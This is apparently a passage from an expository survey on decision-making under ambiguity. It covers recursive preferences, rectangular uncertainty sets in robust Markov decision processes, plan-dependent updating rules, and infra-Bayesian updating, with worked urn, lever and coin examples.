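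An exponential φ implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how the agent compares an uncertain act with a sure one. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that a much wider class of agents that receive consumption in every period must have this property if their preferences are recursive. They assume that one plan is at least as good as another if its consumption stream is at least as good in every state.

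Their argument compares sure payments that arrive at different times. Suppose two plans are identical except that one pays 1 now and the other instead pays 10 more in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.1, they give the same lifetime utility in every state, so the agent must be indifferent. In a recursion, however, the agent adds today's payment after it has evaluated the uncertain future, whereas the later payment is part of that future. The plans get the same value only if a sure amount adds the same value before or after that evaluation. In one of Marinacci and colleagues' examples, an agent that becomes less ambiguity-averse as it gets richer values the plans at 1.0645 and 1.0648, which violates the assumption.

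They express the link between the two evaluations as

$$I_0(\xi)=\beta\,I_{+1}\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,I_0(\xi^1)\Big).$$

I₀ gives the certainty equivalent of an uncertain lifetime utility ξ, I₊₁ does the same for uncertainty about the next step, and ξ¹ describes what remains of ξ after each possible next observation. They call this equation generalized rectangularity because, for maxmin agents, it holds exactly when the set of priors is rectangular.

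The restriction is a drawback, since experiments by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido suggest that people become less ambiguity-averse as they become better off. Marinacci and colleagues propose keeping the recursion but weakening the assumption about streams, so that the agent has to prefer a plan only if it is at least as good in every period and every state. The agent then no longer has a single sure equivalent for lifetime utility.

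Recursion does not force constant absolute ambiguity aversion when only the final payoff matters, as in the urn. Marinacci and colleagues show this with an agent that can have any attitude to uncertainty. But that agent uses a single probability distribution, so it could not make Ellsberg's choices either.

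## Rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes

Engineers who plan with uncertain probabilities use a recursion much like Epstein and Schneider's. The engineers' basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the system's state s and picks an action a. A state here is the system's current condition, such as a patient's health or a shop's stock, not a complete description of how all the uncertainty turns out. The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for picking actions and may use randomness or memory of the past. The agent wants to maximize expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

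If the agent knows P, the best value v(s) it can get from each state satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

### The robust Bellman equation

In practice, people estimate the transition probabilities P from limited data. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that P lies in some set, often a region around the estimates, and judges each policy by its worst-case value, the lowest expected total reward over that set. If the set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true P, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the chosen policy's true expected total reward is no lower than its worst-case value.

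Garud Iyengar published a robust version of Bellman's equation in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

The set 𝒫ₛₐ contains the possible distributions of the next state after action a in state s. The equation assumes state-action rectangularity, which means that the full set contains every combination of one distribution from each 𝒫ₛₐ. Learning the true probabilities for one state-action pair would then rule out no distributions for any other pair. The agent can compute v by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

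State rectangularity is a weaker condition. Transitions from different states must still vary separately, but one unknown may affect several actions in the same state. The agent then chooses a probability π(a) for each action before taking the minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

A machine with two levers illustrates the difference. The left lever wins 1 with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Under state rectangularity the same p governs both levers, so an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/2. This is the same hedge as tossing a coin to choose between red and yellow in the urn. Under state-action rectangularity, both levers may have a winning probability of 0.2 at once, so the agent cannot guarantee a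 probability of winning above 0.2. The stronger condition makes planning simpler, but it discards what the agent knew about how the levers are related.

Randomizing can therefore be necessary under state rectangularity. In one example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If the set is closed and convex as well as state-rectangular, at least one best policy still needs no memory.

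### What becomes hard without rectangularity

The agent can reverse its plan, as it did with the urn, when one unknown governs several states. In a simplified version of another example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A it receives 1 with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown and can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In B it can take nothing or accept a gamble that wins 1 with the same probability p and loses 1 otherwise.

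Before the coin toss, the best plan is to accept the gamble in B half the time. The gamble pays when A does not, so this plan is worth 1/4 for every p, whereas always gambling or never gambling guarantees nothing. But an agent in B refuses the gamble because p might be 0, so no single policy is best from every starting point.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that this problem is general. For a closed, convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is state-rectangular. For other sets, solving the equation gives the value for the set's rectangular hull, which is the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it.

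Computing the right answer for the original set may be impractical, because even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a tour along one-way roads can visit each city once and return home.

The cities become states, and the agent makes no choices but earns 1 whenever it is at home. An imaginary adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads into each city must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads out, so the adversary can't set each city's probabilities independently. This condition also limits the expected time between visits home to n steps. The adversary can push the agent's value down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the agent returns home after exactly n steps every time, which is possible only if a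 tour exists. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore solve the tour problem.

State rectangularity removes this difficulty for policies without memory. The adversary can treat each state separately, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are the possible transition probabilities. Without rectangularity, choosing the best policy can be NP-hard even with only two possible transition models. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex uncertainty sets.

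Some nonrectangular problems are easier. In r-rectangular sets, for example, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, each of which the adversary picks separately. Under some conditions on the rewards, the adversary's problem is again an ordinary Markov decision process.

The best policy is even easier to compute when only the rewards are uncertain. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of possible reward functions, it can use linear programming, even when one unknown affects the rewards in every state. This works because a policy determines how often each transition occurs, and the total reward is linear in those frequencies. But the agent can still reverse its plans, as it would in the example with states A and B if p were an unknown feature of the rewards.

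### One unknown chance in two steps

An unknown but fixed parameter breaks rectangularity because it ties together what happens at different times, as in Epstein and Schneider's example of a quantity that rises or falls. Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed probability p between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent receives 1 if two tosses have different outcomes. A Markov decision process for this problem needs a starting state, a state for "heads first" and a state for "tails first". The same p governs the next toss in all three.

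The probability that the outcomes differ is

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, where it equals 0.32.

Now suppose an adversary may choose p again after the first toss. It picks 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails, so the second toss differs from the first with probability 0.2. The bet is then worth 0.2, whatever p was on the first toss. The rectangular hull gives the same value because it lets the second toss's p depend on how the first toss landed.

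The agent that knows p is fixed is dynamically inconsistent. Before the first toss, its probability that the outcomes will differ ranges from 0.32 to 0.5. After the toss, full Bayesian updating dilates this range to 0.2 to 0.8, whichever side came up. If somebody then offers 0.25 for the bet, the agent sells, although its best plan before the toss was to keep the bet, which it valued at 0.32. An agent that uses the rectangular hull is consistent because it plans from the start to sell, but it also ends up with 0.25.

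Yanç (2026) notes in *The Price of Relearning* that a planner replaces a fixed-parameter model with its hull whenever it picks the probabilities for each step separately, from the range allowed at that step.

Repeated visits to a single state need not cause this problem. Iyengar proved that, under state-action rectangularity, an adversary gains nothing from choosing again on each visit. Against a policy without memory, the worst distribution in a given state is the same on every visit. The two-toss example is different because the adversary does best with a high p in one state and a low p in another.

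### What an agent can learn about

An agent can learn about a parameter that stays fixed, but not about an adversary that makes a new choice at each visit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows this with an example that works like the lever machine. The agent returns to the same two levers every second step. One always wins and the other always loses, but the agent does not know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantees are as follows.

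| Policy | Winning lever fixed at the start | Adversary chooses again at each visit |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin every time | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Pull one lever at random, then always use the lever that the result favours | 4.29 | 0.45 |

When the winning lever is fixed, one pull reveals which lever it is, and the agent wins from then on. When an adversary chooses the winning lever again before each pull, the first result gives no information about the next, and an agent that relies on it becomes predictable and loses every later pull. Planning with a rectangular set can therefore lead an agent to ignore evidence that would have been useful.

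However, fixing the parameter is not enough to make a maxmin agent value learning. Suppose p is fixed but may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If p is 1/2, both levers are equally good and there is nothing to learn, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half the time. Choosing a lever by coin toss on every pull guarantees that much. An agent could instead pull one lever at random, then stay with it after a win or switch permanently after a loss. It would win each later pull with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.2 or 0.8 and never less than 1/2. This learning policy does better than the coin toss at every value of p except 1/2, but the maxmin rule ranks the two equally because their worst cases are the same.

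### When the adversary moves

Suppose the adversary can choose afresh at each step. If it sees both the state and the agent's action before choosing, any set of transition probabilities gives the same values as its state-action-rectangular hull. If it sees only the state, the set gives the same values as its state-rectangular hull. On the lever machine, the agent's guarantee is 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In both cases, at least one optimal policy needs no memory.

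If the adversary must choose before it sees the current state, the original set matters again. Suppose a system has two states and gives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One transition model sends it to the first state from anywhere, and the other sends it to the second. The adversary may use either model or a mixture. If it alternates between the two, the system moves at every step and gives no reward, whereas any fixed mixture gives some. The agent may also do better by changing its policy over time. In another example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, it can guarantee 5/16 by doing so, but only 3/10 with a policy that always acts the same way in the same state.

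These details matter even more when the agent has only partial observations of the state, as in the robust problems that Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) study in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*. In one of their examples, a delivery drone estimates its own location. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while the wind changes the probabilities as it flies. In intermediate cases, nature can delay a choice but must eventually commit to it.

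With full observation and state-action rectangularity, a planner can treat unknown transition probabilities the same way whether they stay fixed or change over time. Bovy and colleagues prove that under partial observation these two assumptions can give different optimal values. The value can also depend on whether the agent or nature moves first. Earlier algorithms were based on different assumptions about both points, often unstated, so two programs could return different policies for what looked like the same problem. Bovy and colleagues translate each version into a game between the agent and nature, and use the games to prove that optimal values exist when the number of steps is finite.

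### Robust methods that learn from data

A robust planner can also keep collecting data and build a new set around each new estimate. The new set may differ from the Bayesian update of the old one, and that difference alone could reverse a plan. Yanç finds that evaluating the effect of this rebuilding takes polynomial time for a finite model that lists all its possibilities explicitly. Certifying a bound that holds for every possible reward function is NP-hard.

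Another approach changes how the agent represents its uncertainty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents judge policies by their worst case but also keep track of value from branches that observations have ruled out. Robust Markov decision processes usually assume that the environment does not respond to the agent's policy, but this agent does not need that assumption. In a test with ambiguous probabilities, its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was lower than that of standard learning agents. But the implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as repeated choices between the same levers. The test therefore does not show how well the method would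 plan when transitions in many states depend on the same unknown.

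## Updating rules that depend on the earlier plan

The rectangular hull makes an agent consistent by changing its preferences before the observation. An agent can also be made consistent by keeping those preferences, including Ellsberg's choices, and changing the ones it has after the observation. These later preferences must then depend on the plan the agent was following, which violates consequentialism.

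### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina defended this approach in 1989 for agents that know the probabilities but do not maximise expected utility. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote him, a consequentialist "snips" the decision tree just before the current choice and throws the rest away. This is harmless if the agent's preferences separate across events, but Machina argued that otherwise a risk the agent has borne can still matter to it after the risk is resolved.

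In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. When Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and he asks for another toss. A consequentialist mother would have to agree, both then and after every later toss. The mother in the example instead answers that Benjamin has had his chance.

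In the urn example, the payoff on yellow protected the bet on red against a shortage of red balls. Under Machina's reasoning, the agent can still take that protection into account after it learns that the ball is not yellow.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a related idea, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that McClennen does not specify how an agent keeps to its plan when its present preferences favour something else. An updating rule that depends on the plan avoids this conflict by changing those preferences.

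### What the agent imagines it would have received

Gilboa and Schmeidler provided a family of conditional preferences that can be adapted for this purpose. Choose an act h, and write f_E h for the act that pays like f on E and like h outside it. After E, the agent prefers f to g if, in advance, it preferred f_E h to g_E h:

$$f\succsim_E^{h} g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f_E h\ \succsim\ g_E h.$$

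In the urn, h matters only through y, its payoff on yellow. For y between 0 and 1, the act (1,0,y) is worth 1/3 + y/4 in advance and (0,1,y) is worth 1/4 + 5y/12. After learning "not yellow", the agent therefore bets on black if y is below 1/2 and on red if y is above 1/2.

If y is fixed, the agent abandons at least one of its plans. If y is always 1, the best prize, the agent ranks the bets as it would under maximum-likelihood updating and abandons its plan to bet on black when yellow actually pays 0. If y is always 0, it abandons its plan to bet on red when yellow actually pays 1. If y is always 1/2, it abandons both plans. It is then indifferent between betting on red and black, but prefers the hedge that pays 19/36 on both, because when yellow is taken to pay 1/2, the hedge is worth about 0.52 in advance and either bet about 0.46.

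These reversals disappear if h is the plan itself, as in Machina and Schmeidler's rule. Suppose the agent chose plan g, and another available plan f pays the same as g outside E. Then f_E g is f and g_E g is g, so after E the agent repeats the comparison it made in advance, when it found g at least as good as f.

A maxmin agent can follow this rule, but its later preferences no longer correspond to a set of probabilities for black and red. With 1 stored on yellow, an act that pays b on black and r on red is worth

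$$\tfrac13 b+\tfrac23+\min_{\alpha}\ \alpha\,(r-1).$$

The worst case changes when r passes 1, whereas for a maxmin agent with a set of posteriors it would change when r passes b. This is why the agent's favourite colour can depend on the size of the prizes.

### Choosing which priors to update

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted the agent to remain a maxmin agent after the observation and to keep applying Bayes' rule to its priors. Their rules update only some of the priors, and which ones they update depends on the problem and on the plan the agent chose.

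Let g be that plan. A prior supports g if an agent with that prior alone would find g at least as good as every available plan that pays the same outside E. In symbols, the supporting priors are

$$Q=\{\,q\in C:\ \mathbb{E}_q[u(g)]\ge\mathbb{E}_q[u(f)]\ \text{for all available } f \text{ equal to } g \text{ outside } E\,\}.$$

Hanany and Klibanoff assume that the agent can randomise between plans and that every prior gives E a positive probability. They prove that a rule of this kind is dynamically consistent exactly when updating some supporting prior gives a posterior that is the worst case for g among those the agent keeps.

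One direction is easy to prove. Let r be that supporting prior. After E, the value of g is its expected utility under r given E. No available f that matches g outside E does better under r, and the worst case for f is no higher than its expected utility under r, so g remains best. The proof of the other direction uses planes that separate the available plans from the better ones. A similar argument shows that a supporting prior always exists.

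The theorem also shows how much ambiguity the agent can keep. The agent finds the supporting prior under which g does worst given E, then keeps the posterior of every prior in C under which g does at least that well given E. If it also kept the posterior of any other prior in C, it would be willing to abandon g for some available plan.

In the urn example, a prior supports a bet on black if it has no more red balls than black ones, and a bet on red if it has at least as many red balls as black.

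| Payoff on yellow | Planned bet | Red balls out of 120 | Probability of black | Probability of black if the hedge is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 30 to 40 | 1/2 to 4/7 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| 1 | Red | 40 to 50 | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

Without the hedge, the agent could use the single posterior that gives each colour a probability of 1/2 in both versions. Adding the hedge changes the agent's probabilities, even though the agent never chooses it. The two ranges no longer overlap, and the agent must believe that black is more likely than red if yellow would have paid 0, and less likely if yellow would have paid 1.

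In the matching example, the agent plans to bet on heads whatever the signal, even though it could take a sure 0.4. After a match, the bet wins with probability θ, so the supporting priors are those with θ of at least 0.4. After a mismatch, it wins with probability 1 − θ, so they are those with θ of at most 0.6. Either way, the probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. The signal still dilates this probability, but the agent is now willing to bet and has no reason to pay to avoid the signal. The lower end of the range equals the sure payment the agent turned down. If that payment had been 0.2, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.9, although the payment gives no information about either coin.

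Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this dependence on the menu, the set of available plans, is unavoidable. No rule that yields maxmin preferences with the same utilities can be dynamically consistent if it depends only on the event, the original preferences and the chosen plan. All the earlier rules for updating sets of priors, including full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating, are therefore dynamically inconsistent. The agent can, however, ignore options that another available plan dominates once E has occurred.

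An updating rule can ignore which of several equally good plans the agent picked, but this can eliminate ambiguity. In one example, three states are possible and the agent learns that the third has not occurred. If the agent wants plans that tied in advance to remain tied, the first state's probability can range from 0.125 to 0.6 under one of the best plans and from 0.6 to 7/9 under another. Only 0.6 is in both ranges, so a rule that ignores which plan the agent picked must assign exactly that probability, which leaves no ambiguity.

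These rules also achieve only a fairly weak form of consistency. Suppose the agent can choose any mixture of (1,2,1) and (3,0,1) in the urn. Its unique best plan is (2,1,1), worth 4/3. To keep that plan after "not yellow", its lowest probability for black must be exactly 1/2. It is then indifferent between the plan, which pays 2 on black and 1 on red, and a sure 3/2. It is willing to carry out the plan it used to strictly prefer, but a tiny bonus added to the sure payoff would make it switch. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no maxmin updating rule can always preserve strict preferences for the chosen plan. Nor can one preserve the ranking of all available plans that agree outside E.

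If the set of priors is rectangular for the observation, the updating rule does not need to depend on the earlier plan, and the largest dynamically consistent rule is the same as full Bayesian updating.

### Other kinds of ambiguity aversion

*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the theorem to nearly all continuous preferences under which mixing two acts never produces an act worse than both. The condition is again geometric, requiring that some probability distribution support both the set of available plans and the agent's new indifference curve at the chosen plan. The same approach covers agents that minimise their largest expected regret over a set of priors.

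The dependence on the menu turns out to come from the kinks in maxmin preferences. In the smooth ambiguity model, where the agent has probabilities π over the possible distributions p, a consistent rule needs only the plan. It multiplies the ordinary Bayesian weight on each p by a correction:

$$\pi_E(p)\ \propto\ \pi(p)\,p(E)\ \frac{\phi'\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(g)]\big)}{\phi'\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(g)\mid E]\big)}.$$

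Because φ is concave, its slope φ′ falls as utility rises, so the correction gives more weight to distributions under which the plan's expected utility is higher given E than it was before. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this is the only consistent rule among those that reweight Bayes' rule in a way that doesn't depend on π. The rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. If φ is strictly concave, the agent's strict preferences for its plan also stay strict.

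Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two urns. A third of the balls in each urn are black. Red balls make up one third of the rest in one urn and two thirds in the other. After the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the urn with fewer red balls a weight of 0.417. With φ(x) = −e^(−x), the corrected weight on that urn is 0.459 if yellow pays 0 and the agent planned to bet on black, and 0.376 if yellow pays 1 and it planned to bet on red.

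Multiplier preferences need no correction. The agent updates its reference model by Bayes' rule and leaves its distrust of the model unchanged. This is expected, because multiplier preferences behave like expected utility on the urn bets.

### Is this the sunk-cost fallacy?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that agents of this kind let sunk costs affect their choices, a mistake that economics students learn to avoid. Scaled to the urn's payoffs, their example lets the agent pay S before the draw to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1. Paying and planning to bet on red is worth 2/3 − S, and not paying and planning to bet on black is worth 1/3, so the agent pays at a price of 0.30 but not at 0.35. If the ball is not yellow, the agent that paid then bets on red and the agent that didn't pay bets on black. But neither bet recovers the money, and the two agents have the same information about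 the ball. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009), the published version of their critique, lists sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs among the behaviours most economists would consider absurd or irrational.

Siniscalchi replies that the example does not depend on the cost. Even if S is zero, an agent that would have received 1 on yellow and an agent that would have received 0 bet on different colours. The cost only determines which of the two situations the agent chooses to enter.

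The agent with the urn also differs from someone who commits the usual sunk-cost fallacy, because it has to consider the payoff on yellow to follow its best plan. Someone who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive would probably have agreed, before buying it, that leaving was the better plan, so considering the money leads them away from a sensible plan. The name "sunk cost" therefore makes the agent's behaviour sound worse than it is.

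A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that these rules make the agent's probabilities depend on a payoff it can no longer receive. Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Siniscalchi shares this concern, although he doesn't think the agent is irrational. In his example, an urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 0, the largest consistent rule keeps every prior. If yellow would have paid 1 and the agent planned to bet on red, the rule keeps only the prior that makes all three colours equally likely. The same news therefore leaves ambiguity in the first case but not in the second, which Siniscalchi finds hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity comes from the quality of one's information. He adds that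 the problem arises only with ambiguity, because an agent that ranks acts by a single distribution can let that ranking depend on its earlier plan, as Machina proposed, without changing its view of which events are more likely.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts part of the critique but argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness, and that robust choices legitimately depend on context. A defender of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules could similarly treat the updated set as a guide to one decision. The agent would still know that the urn may hold anywhere from 30 to 50 red balls. On that reading, though, the updated set would poorly describe what the agent has learned.

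Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the rules are circular. An agent normally updates to find the best act, but under these rules it must know the best plan before it can update. In their view, following the rules only amounts to making a plan and sticking to it. This is largely true of the choices the plan covered, where a resolute agent would behave the same way without updating. Hanany and Klibanoff's best defence is that an agent choosing its updating rule in advance would want a consistent one, since no other rule gives it a higher value by its original standard.

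### Memory, surprises and where to begin

An agent that uses these rules must remember more than a consequentialist does. Under Machina and Schmeidler's rule, it must remember its original preferences and the payoffs the plan would have given outside E. Infra-Bayesian updating stores these payoffs explicitly. The smooth rule requires the plan, and the maxmin rules require both the plan and the relevant part of the menu. The agent must also work out the plan in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that a Bayesian can instead wait and compute the best action only for the contingency that occurs, which may be exponentially simpler. With twenty yes-or-no observations, a complete plan covers more than a million possible sequences.

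The updated set matters most when the agent receives an offer it did not plan for. Hanany and Klibanoff assume that its new preferences also apply to such offers. Suppose two copies of the agent start with the same priors, both have the hedge available, and both learn that the ball is not yellow. They have the same information, but yellow would have paid the first copy 0 and the second copy 1. The first now gives black a probability of at least 19/36, and the second gives it at most 17/36. The first will therefore gladly pay 1/2 for a ticket on black, and the second will gladly sell it at that price.

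Full Bayesian updating is a natural default for an agent with no earlier plan. If the agent had only one available course of action, every prior supports that course, so the largest consistent rule keeps all the posteriors. But an agent that starts without a plan may do something it would have ruled out if it had thought about the problem earlier.

The agent could instead work out the plan it would have made. To do this, it has to decide what it would have received if the ball had been yellow. In the urn example, it bets on black if that amount is below 1/2 and on red if it is above. If nobody has told the agent the amount, it has to guess about a situation that can no longer arise. It must also decide how far back to go, since it may have made earlier observations, and different starting points can give different plans.

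Bayesian agents also have trouble choosing a starting point. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) acknowledge in *Rejoinder* that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. But once a Bayesian agent has a prior, it can treat any later moment as the beginning, because its current probabilities contain everything it needs from the past.

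## Infra-Bayesian updating

A maxmin agent can also keep to its original plan by consulting only its current beliefs, if those beliefs record more than probabilities. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published in 2020, the agent pairs each prior with a number that records the value of branches its observations have ruled out.

### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

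Kosoy and Appel first presented the theory online as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted to describe learning by agents whose hypotheses cannot include an exact description of the world. Most theories of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about, because an exact hypothesis would have to describe the agent itself and anything more complex than the agent. It also fails when somebody in the environment predicts the agent's choices, since the agent cannot fully model its predictor. Brittany Gelb argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that this problem matters for making AI systems do what people want.

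In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits. An agent might suspect that every second bit is 0 but have no idea about the others, which may follow a pattern too complex for any computer to generate. An infra-Bayesian agent can represent this suspicion as a single hypothesis, the set of all distributions that make every second bit 0. A Bayesian would average over the set and end up with definite probabilities for the other bits too. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to many such hypotheses and can learn any regularity that one of them captures.

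Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel began with plain sets of priors but found that full Bayesian updating made their agent dynamically inconsistent. The agent could still have chosen its whole policy in advance and followed it, but they also wanted a rule for updating.

### Affine measures

Rescale utilities so that the worst possible outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, b). The first part, m = λμ, is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ ≥ 0, and the second is a number b ≥ 0. An a-measure values an act f at λ𝔼_μ[f] + b, where f now stands for the utilities the act yields. Writing m(f) for the first term, the agent's worst-case expectation over a set B of a-measures is

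$$h(f)=\min_{(m,b)\in B}\ \big[\,m(f)+b\,\big].$$

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures that meets some technical conditions and assigns the value 0 to an act that yields 0 everywhere and the value 1 to an act that yields 1 everywhere. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every stored number is 0.

Kosoy and Appel introduce the scale to record how well each prior predicted an observation. Suppose one prior gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Full Bayesian updating rescales both to 1, which erases the difference, while Kosoy and Appel's agent leaves them at 0.5 and 0.01.

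Scaling alone would make matters worse for a maxmin agent. If an act has a conditional expected payoff of 0.1 under the first prior and 0.9 under the second, the scaled values are 0.05 and 0.009. The agent would then judge the act by the second prior only because that prior gave the observation such a low probability. The stored number corrects this. If the agent's plan would have yielded a payoff of 1 had the observation not occurred, the stored values are 0.5 for the first prior and 0.99 for the second. The totals are 0.55 and 0.999, so the first prior is the worst case, as it was before the observation.

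### The update in two steps

Let g be the off-event payoff, meaning what the agent's plan would have paid in each state outside the observed event E. The agent first cuts each measure down to E and adds the lost value to the stored number:

$$(m,b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(m\cdot 1_E,\ \ b+m(1_{E^c}\,g)\big).$$

Here 1_E is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. To renormalise, the agent then subtracts the worst-case value of receiving 0 everywhere on E from every stored number. Finally, it divides both parts of each pair by the difference between the worst-case values of receiving 1 and 0 everywhere on E.

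The two steps together give a formula for the updated worst-case expectation. With f_E g for the act that pays like f on E and like g outside it, the formula is

$$h(f\mid E,g)=\frac{h(f_E g)-h(0_E g)}{h(1_E g)-h(0_E g)}.$$

For a single prior p, the payoffs outside E add the same amount, p(Eᶜ)𝔼_p[g | Eᶜ], to every term. They cancel, leaving

$$h(f\mid E,g)=\frac{p(E)\,\mathbb{E}_p[f\mid E]}{p(E)}=\mathbb{E}_p[f\mid E],$$

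which is Bayes' rule. With several priors, g generally does not cancel.

The formula depends on f only through h(f_E g), so the agent ranks acts after E by Machina and Schmeidler's rule, which makes it dynamically consistent. Kosoy has acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper contains an equivalent rule, expressed through rankings of acts instead of a-measures. She regards connecting sets of priors to reinforcement learning theory as the main new contribution, as she also told Filan.

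The a-measures make the rule easier to use. After an update, the agent no longer needs its original preferences or a record of what it would have received in each excluded state, because one number per prior summarises both. If g stays the same, updating on two events one after the other gives the same result as updating on both at once, a property that maximum-likelihood updating lacks.

The denominator replaces the probability of E, but it measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens in E. If it is zero, the update is undefined. Suppose the urn might hold no red balls, the agent's plan paid 0 on every other colour, and the agent learns that the ball is red. The worst case was an urn with no red balls, so no payoff on red could have raised the guarantee, and so the denominator is zero. A Bayesian update is also undefined after an observation that had probability 0.

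### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the rule with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent faces one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it receives 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the agent receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

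| Policy | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what the coin shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these policies is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads probability 1/2, so full Bayesian updating leaves the agent with the same two environments. Saying "heads" would yield 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would yield 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent, even though saying "heads" would halve the guarantee it had before the toss.

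The infra-Bayesian agent remembers that it would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. That branch was worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Before renormalising, the agent therefore compares

$$\text{“heads”}:\ \min(0.5+0.5,\ 0+0.25)=0.25,\qquad \text{“tails”}:\ \min(0+0.5,\ 0.5+0.25)=0.5.$$

The agent says "tails", as planned. To renormalise, it subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. COPY then has a scale of 1 and a stored number of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a scale of 1 and a stored number of 0. Saying "heads" is now worth 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5.

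The result depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. Suppose it had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails. The stored values are then 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so saying "heads" is worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0. The agent now says "heads", which is the best choice given that plan.

Kosoy and Appel consider only deterministic policies, partly because they don't want to assume that the agent has a source of randomness hidden from its environment. With such a source, the agent could guarantee 0.625 by saying "tails" every time after tails and three quarters of the time after heads. The update would preserve that plan as well.

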